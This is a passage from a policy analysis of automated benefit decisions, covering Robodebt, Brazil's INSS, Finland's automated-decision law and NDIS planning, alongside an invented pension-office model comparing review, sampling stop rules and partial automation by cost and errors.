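A better test would compare court cases with refusals. Filings in 2025 were about 4.4 times their 2020 level. If refusals rose by the same factor, people were going to court at the same rate as before, and the growth in refusals would account for the whole increase. If refusals only doubled, each one was more than twice as likely to end in court, which would fit the lawyers' complaint about quality. The department could also publish how often it loses or concedes cases, separately for applications that went through triage and those that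 didn't. Until it does, the surge is only weak evidence about what the software does, though it is good evidence that the courts are under strain.

The Winnipeg lawyer Nalini Reddy argues that any efficiency IRCC gains from technology is lost in court. She may be overstating this, since most refused applicants never sue.

### Correcting the case and keeping the rule

Appeals could do much more if an agency treated each success as a warning about similar cases. During Robodebt, tribunal members repeatedly set aside debts because income averaging alone could not prove that a person owed anything. DHS followed each order by recalculating that person's debt from other evidence, but kept averaging everybody else's income. It didn't appeal, though an appeal might have produced a ruling that bound it in every case. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not public, so the next recipient's lawyer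 was unlikely to know about them.

DHS tried the same approach in the Federal Court in 2019. Its lawyers advised that it could defend averaging and get a ruling, or recalculate the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, and it chose to recalculate. It also sought the Solicitor-General's opinion, which finally turned the government against averaging. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, the Royal Commission thought the earlier tribunal decisions should already have stopped the practice. By meeting its liability to repair in each case it lost, the department had delayed the point at which anyone had to answer for the method.

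The pension office could do this without acting in bad faith. Suppose it underpays 200 pensioners because of a faulty rule. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the office corrects 16 pensions, pays the arrears promptly and records 16 complaints as resolved. The other 184 people go on losing money until somebody asks why appeals over the same error keep succeeding.

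## Choosing what to change

An agency that corrects pensions only when people appeal does not fix what causes the errors. It can change this in four broad ways: pay for real reviews, redesign the reviews, let software decide openly with safeguards, or make fewer or simpler decisions. In the invented pension office, ten officers sign 12,000 recalculations a month and miss 384 of the machine's 480 errors. Each option would change the office's wage bill, the number of errors that remain and who has to answer for them.

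### Paying for full reviews

Full reviews would need 40 more officers at 200,000 a month, and on the assumed catch rates they would cut missed errors from 384 to 96. They would also make responsibility clearer, because it is fair to hold an officer responsible for signing a result if the officer has 25 minutes, the evidence and the power to reject it.

An agency may not be able to hire people that fast. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that one American state estimated during the pandemic that it needed at least three times as many staff to handle unemployment claims, but its staff grew by only 42% from 2020 to 2021. Before hiring anyone, the pension office could test whether longer reviews catch more errors. It could plant errors in a few hundred cases, allow five minutes for half of the cases and 25 for the rest, and compare the catch rates.

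### Changing how officers review

An officer who sees the machine's figure first may only check whether it looks plausible. The office could instead show the officer the earnings record and hide the machine's figure until the officer has entered one. The office would close the case if the two figures match; otherwise the officer would look for the reason, and a colleague would settle any case still in doubt. The log would then show what the officer concluded alone, which can't be learned from an ordinary approval.

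In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion were right about half as often as those who worked alone, so people who kept to their own first answers might do much better. But nobody there answered first and saw the suggestion afterwards, and people who can revise an answer may still adopt the machine's suggestion. Settling this would take a trial with benefits officials. Working out a pension takes most of a 25-minute review, so an officer with five minutes can't do it. Where officers already have 25 minutes, having them answer before they see the suggestion would add almost no time.

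Asking officers for reasons when they accept a result, as well as when they reject one, would remove the extra effort that makes rejection harder than approval. A half-minute note on each of 11,520 approvals would take 5,760 minutes, or just under 10% of the officers' time. The evidence for this measure is thin. Polish clerks had other reasons to avoid making corrections, and neither Poland nor the Home Office compared requiring reasons for only one choice with requiring them for both.

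Officers could also paste the same sentence into every file. It would be better to require them to enter a fact found only in the evidence, such as the date of the last contribution in the earnings record. An auditor can check a sample of these dates. An officer who enters the right one has at least opened the record, which officers in the invented office do in only 30% of cases.

A cap on cases per day stops managers from asking officers to sign more decisions than they have time to consider. Brazil's social security institute, INSS, does nearly the opposite by paying staff more for meeting productivity targets. According to the news agency Folhapress, the federal audit court found that INSS staff thought management valued productivity much more than the quality of their analysis. Of the staff it surveyed, 73% said their workload made it harder to keep up with changes in the law, and 40%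 said they mostly worked beyond their hours to meet the targets. In March 2026, INSS (2026) said it was expanding a national queue of cases linked to bonus payments.

The Brazilian evidence suggests that targets do harm, but it doesn't show how many errors a cap would prevent, because the audit court didn't compare capped and uncapped staff. The busier of the two British visa offices even kept better notes. A cap also wouldn't reduce the number of incoming cases, so the backlog would grow without more staff.

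The audit court also pointed out that automation takes the easy cases, so the ones left for staff are harder and the old target becomes too high. This applies to any agency with targets. Suppose half of the pension office's cases need 10 minutes and half need 40, for an average of 25. An officer with 300 minutes a day can do 12 of the mixed cases but only seven or eight of the hard ones. If software takes over the easy half and the target stays at 12, the officer has 25 minutes for each hard case instead of the 40 it needs.

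A ban on bulk approval requires officers to open and sign cases one at a time. Bulk approval can remove any chance of review, as it did for the 735 foreign students. An internal audit by INSS (2023) also found that the institute had closed tasks automatically or in batches without making sure anyone had analysed them. But a ban alone may only add clicks, because an officer can sign cases one by one without reading them. The ban is more useful together with the question about the last contribution. It should also have an exception for corrections that benefit everyone affected, because an office that has underpaid 200 people through one faulty rule should not make them wait for 200 separate signatures.

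### A rule for stopping the batch

Under the last redesign measure, officers do not see every case. Each month they fully review a random sample of the batch before the rest takes effect. If they find too many errors, nothing in the batch goes out until someone has found the cause.

Suppose the pension office samples 200 recalculations from a batch of 9,800. At the usual 4% error rate, the sample contains eight errors on average, and officers who catch 80% of them find six or seven. The office decides to stop the batch if they find 12 or more. It can calculate the chance of finding that many from the binomial distribution.

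| Error rate in the batch (invented) | Errors found on average | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, as usual | 6.4 | 3% |
| 6% | 9.6 | 25% |
| 8% | 12.8 | 63% |
| 10% | 16 | 88% |

The rule would give a false alarm about once every three years and would usually detect a doubling of the error rate. It is poor at detecting smaller faults. A fault that miscalculates 200 pensions raises the error rate from 4% to about 6%, and the batch would still go out three times out of four. The office can add a second trigger, which stops the batch if two errors in the sample have the same new cause. Officers would find at least two of the 200 miscalculated pensions in more than four months out of five.

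Some agencies already take samples. Finnish Customs has staff handle some cases that software could decide, chosen partly at random. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) recommends that agencies regularly check a random sample of AI outputs, partly so that staff keep the expertise to do the work themselves. There is still no evidence that a stop rule reduces errors in a benefits office, but Brazil's experience suggests why the stop should be automatic. The audit court's rapporteur called the level of wrong refusals there "above the maximum acceptable limit", but INSS kept automating, with a target of having software decide 55% of claims by the end of 2025.

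### The case for more automation

All these measures are meant to keep officials involved, but many applicants have good reason to care more about speed. Martin and colleagues report that American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but less than 60% when claims surged. People without savings can't easily wait a month for their first payment. Officials also make mistakes. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 nearly half of all refusals of food assistance were improper or came without adequate notice, although this includes correct refusals that were badly explained. Officials can be inconsistent too, as they were in the Polish job centres.

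Martin and colleagues argue that a tool should get more scrutiny the more it decides by itself. Software that makes scanned documents readable needs far less scrutiny than software that refuses a claim. They also warn that a right to opt out of every use of AI could force agencies to run two systems side by side, slowing everyone's claims. Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure whether officials or software are more likely to wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. This is a fair standard, and software sometimes fails it badly. Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 unemployment claimants of fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong.

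### Brazil: refusals by officials and by software

INSS has come closer than most agencies to providing that comparison. According to Folhapress, the audit court found that officials wrongly refused 13.2% of the cases it examined from 2023, while software wrongly refused 10.94% of those it examined from January to May 2024.

The comparison is less favourable to software than it looks, because officials get the claims with complicated documents, and a system that decides only easy cases should make fewer mistakes. The periods compared also differ. A further 28.64% of the automatic cases had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal, and if all of those refusals were wrong, the software's error rate would be nearly 40%. INSS replied that its own quality programme had upheld 91.8% of almost 30,000 decisions, but this figure appears to include grants as well as refusals. A fair comparison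 would require INSS to give officials a random sample of the claims that software decides.

*Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), by INSS's internal auditors, reports that the software refused 280,231 claims for six types of benefit between January and June 2025. If the lower error rate of 10.94% also applies to these refusals, about 31,000 people were wrongly refused in six months. Those who appeal wait 278 days on average for an answer, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

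The auditors found that conflicting information was a likely cause of many bad refusals. In 110 of the 261 refusals they examined, the software refused the claim because the applicant's typed answers conflicted with their own attachments or with the national record of contributions. An official who compared them could have seen the conflict. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (2024), a study of automation at INSS based on government audits, concluded that automation speeds up grants but creates barriers for people with weaker digital skills, who are presumably also more likely to misread a question on a form. The agency could send such conflicts to staff, or just ask clearer questions.

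Grants caused problems as well. The auditors compared 60 automatically granted pensions with the estimates applicants saw when they applied. In 29 cases the pension was lower than the estimate, and in the worst it was R$2,539 a month instead of R$5,776. The estimate counts all recorded contributions, but the software calculates the pension only from those without unresolved queries. Some of the queries might have been justified, so a lower pension was not necessarily wrong, but applicants had no chance to resolve the queries before the software set the amount.

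JML Grupo's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the audit court gave INSS 180 days to change this. The institute must pay the undisputed amount and formally tell people about any unresolved records that could raise it. Pensioners then receive most of the money while the rest of the claim continues, so INSS doesn't have to choose between speed and accuracy.

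INSS is weakest on accountability for errors. Its auditors found that the institute had not formally specified the scenarios in which software decides a claim. The only performance indicator for automation measured the share of claims that software decided, not the quality of the decisions. A manager could therefore meet the target by refusing more people automatically, and nobody would have to explain the refusals.

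### Finland: a named official behind the rules

Finland has allowed automated administrative decisions under a general law since May 2023 (Finlex, *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen*, 2023). An authority may let software decide a case if no part of it needs case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The software has to follow rules that people wrote in advance. The authority must tell the person in the decision that software made it. The person can ask the authority, free of charge, to reconsider the decision, and software may not decide that request.

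The law treats favourable and unfavourable decisions differently in one way. An authority doesn't have to offer this free reconsideration when the software grants what the person asked for and nobody else is affected. This exemption saves little work, because few people would challenge a decision that gave them what they wanted. But it could matter to someone who asked for a pension and received less than they were due, because it is arguable whether the authority has granted their claim.

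Responsibility moves from the official who signs each case to the officials who approve and run the system. Before using an automated system, an authority must publish a "deployment decision". KEHA Centre, which supports Finland's employment services, published one for statements about jobseekers' entitlement to unemployment benefit. *Automated decision-making* (2024) names the head of unit who presented the system and the director who approved it. The centre also made people responsible for quality and for handling errors, but the document doesn't name them. For at least five years, the centre must be able to show which rules decided a case and where an official took part. INSS could not have done this reliably, because its auditors found some benefits with no matching application on file.

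A named director is a better person to question about a faulty rule than an officer who had five minutes to review a case. Naming someone doesn't guarantee consequences, though. Australia could not sanction its former agency heads over Robodebt. The approach also depends on the rules being clear enough to write down. The KEHA Centre uses no machine learning, and it sends a case to an official if the jobseeker adds an unprompted statement to the file.

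The law covers only decisions that no person reviews and approves, which leaves a gap for rubber-stamping. At PRH, the Finnish business registry, software also prepares draft decisions that an officer finishes, and the registry doesn't count these as automated. An agency that wanted to avoid the published rules and named directors could have officers sign drafts instead. Token signatures would not change the decisions' status under EU data protection law, but a regulator would have to detect them.

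Another objection is that the reform overlooks ordinary citizens and turns them into quality controllers. The legal scholar Riikka Koulu and the sociologist Terhi Esko reached this conclusion after studying the comments that organisations submitted on the draft law, according to the University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*. A free right to reconsideration does depend on people noticing mistakes, as appeals do.

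### Australia: approval without the power to amend

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with disabilities, whose needs are much harder to reduce to rules than a contribution record. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported that, according to an internal briefing for staff of the agency that runs the scheme, a computer program would generate participants' plans from mid-2026 and staff would have no discretion to amend them. An agency executive told a Senate committee that modelling had shown the new system would save money, according to CathNews (2025).

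Two weeks later the agency announced that plans would "always be approved by real people", as quoted in Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*. This is compatible with the Guardian's report. If staff must approve a plan they can't amend, the program's output is the decision, and their approval puts a name on it without serving as a review.

The government's later description leaves more room for judgement. Officials approve a total budget based on an assessment of the person's support needs and a calculation method set out in rules, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026). If a skilled assessor can record everything relevant, human judgement comes before the calculation, much as Finnish law permits. The result then depends on whether the assessment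 allows unusual needs to be recorded and whether the calculation takes them into account.

The department said participants could still appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, but the Guardian reported that the tribunal would no longer be able to change a plan, only send it back for another assessment. Both statements can be true. A second assessment by the same method may well give the same result.

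In May 2026 the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, warned that the new NDIS bill would allow the automation of "evaluative administrative actions" and contained hidden limits on internal and external review (Human Technology Institute 2026). Parliament had passed the laws by late August (NDIS 2026), and the final provisions may differ from those the institute examined. Since 1 October the scheme has also been reducing some support budgets over twelve months (NDIS, *Changes to support budgets from 1 October*, 2026). The reductions alone don't mean that a computer program is setting people's budgets.

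Katherine McAlister, who started a petition against the plan, cares for a 26-year-old son with juvenile Huntington's disease, which gets worse over time and is eventually fatal. A formula based on today's needs could be out of date within months, and an official with discretion could allow for that. But McAlister says that human planners without medical training have repeatedly cut people's budgets. Discretion helps only if the official understands the case and can spend the money. The best argument for keeping discretion in the NDIS is that nobody can list every relevant fact about a disability in advance. That argument is weaker for a pension calculation, where the law already specifies which facts count.

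### Splitting the pension office's cases

An agency doesn't have to treat all its decisions the same way. Suppose 2,200 of the pension office's 12,000 monthly recalculations reduce someone's pension. Fully reviewing these takes 55,000 of the 60,000 minutes. The remaining 5,000 minutes are enough to fully review a random sample of 200 from the other 9,800 cases. The office needs no new staff and openly lets software decide the remaining 9,600 cases.

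If errors are equally common in both groups, 88 of the 480 errors are in the reductions. Officers catch about 70 of those and another six in the sample. That makes roughly 77, fewer than the 96 they caught by spending five minutes on every case. But the split protects people facing a cut much better, because the old reviews caught only about 18 of the 88 errors in their cases.

Errors may be more common in reductions, for example because a missing year of contributions lowers a pension. If 8% of the reductions are wrong, and the total is still 480, the split catches about 146 errors. The split catches more errors than the old system as long as more than about 5.1% of reductions are wrong. Below that rate, the office accepts more errors in total to prevent the ones that take money away from people.

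A pension can increase and still be underpaid. Suppose it rises from 900 to 930 a month when it should have risen to 980. The pensioner sees an increase and has no reason to question it, but loses 50 a month. The Brazilian pensions that fell below their estimates were also granted claims. Sorting cases only by whether the amount goes up or down would miss people like this pensioner.

The office should therefore also send officers any increase where the software left out a record or estimated missing earnings. If there are 600 of these a month, reviewing them fully would take another 15,000 minutes, the work of two and a half officers. That costs 12,500 a month, compared with 200,000 for reviewing everything. If this is too expensive, the office can pay the increase immediately and list the unresolved records in the letter, as INSS now has to do.

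The 9,600 cases outside the sample are solely automated, because checking the sampled cases doesn't count as human involvement in the others. A pension increase has legal effects just as a cut does, so in the EU the office would need a law authorising such decisions. In Britain it could generally go ahead with safeguards, including a human review for anyone who asks.

The calculation does not yet include the time these safeguards take. If only 2% of the 9,600 pensioners ask for a human review, 192 cases at 25 minutes each would use 4,800 of the 5,000 minutes meant for the sample. The office would then have to hire another officer or stop looking for errors that nobody complains about. So the split works without new staff only if very few people use their rights.

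### Making fewer or simpler decisions

Officers also get more time per case if the office makes fewer decisions. The NDIS intends to do this with longer plans and fewer scheduled reviews, according to its *a new way of planning*. If the pension office recalculated each pension half as often, its officers would have 6,000 cases a month and ten minutes for each. At the 35% catch rate assumed earlier for ten-minute reviews, they would catch 84 of 240 errors and miss 156.

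The drop from 384 missed errors exaggerates the benefit, because a wrong pension would last twice as long before the next recalculation. Counting each missed error twice gives 312, which is still about a fifth lower than 384, at no extra cost. But people whose circumstances change would wait longer for an increase, so the office would have to let them ask for an early recalculation.

Some decisions are needed only because an earlier one went wrong. Of the 261 Brazilian applicants whose refusals the auditors examined, 78 had applied again, and one applied ten times in six months. A clearer form might have prevented both the refusals and the repeat claims, and would have cost much less than hiring people to decide those claims.

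Simpler rules can reduce errors too. If the law set a standard amount for missing earnings, the software would not have to estimate them and officers could check the result in a minute. Some people would get less than under a precise calculation, and lawmakers would have to publicly defend that choice. Robodebt simplified the calculation without changing the law, which shifted errors onto claimants instead of reducing them.

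### Cost, errors and who answers

The table compares the responses in the pension office. It assumes that 4% of recalculations are wrong, in both reductions and increases.

| Response (all figures invented) | Change in monthly cost | Errors missed a month | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute reviews, as now | None | 384 | The officer, in name |
| Full review of every case | +200,000 | 96 | The officer |
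| Redesigned five-minute reviews | Small | Unknown without a trial | The officer, with a better record of what they checked |
| Full review of reductions, open automation for most others | None if few people ask for a review | 403 | The officer for reductions, the director who approved the rules for the rest |
| Software decides everything | Saves up to 50,000 | Up to 480 | The director who approved the rules |
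| Half as many recalculations | None | 156, lasting twice as long | The officer, and whoever set the timetable |

Full review is the most accurate option and by far the most expensive. Letting software decide everything saves at most 50,000 a month, and less after the office pays people to handle objections and take samples. It also means 96 fewer corrections a month, so it makes sense mainly if the office uses the savings to fix the rules that cause the errors. Recalculating half as often looks like the best value, but parliament may have to change the law to allow it.

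The choice between the split and the present system depends largely on how often reductions are wrong. The office doesn't know this, but it could find out by having 400 reductions decided again. If this turns up about 32 errors (8%), the split is clearly better. If it turns up about 20 (5%), the two systems catch roughly the same number of errors, and the office can choose the one that protects people from wrongful cuts.
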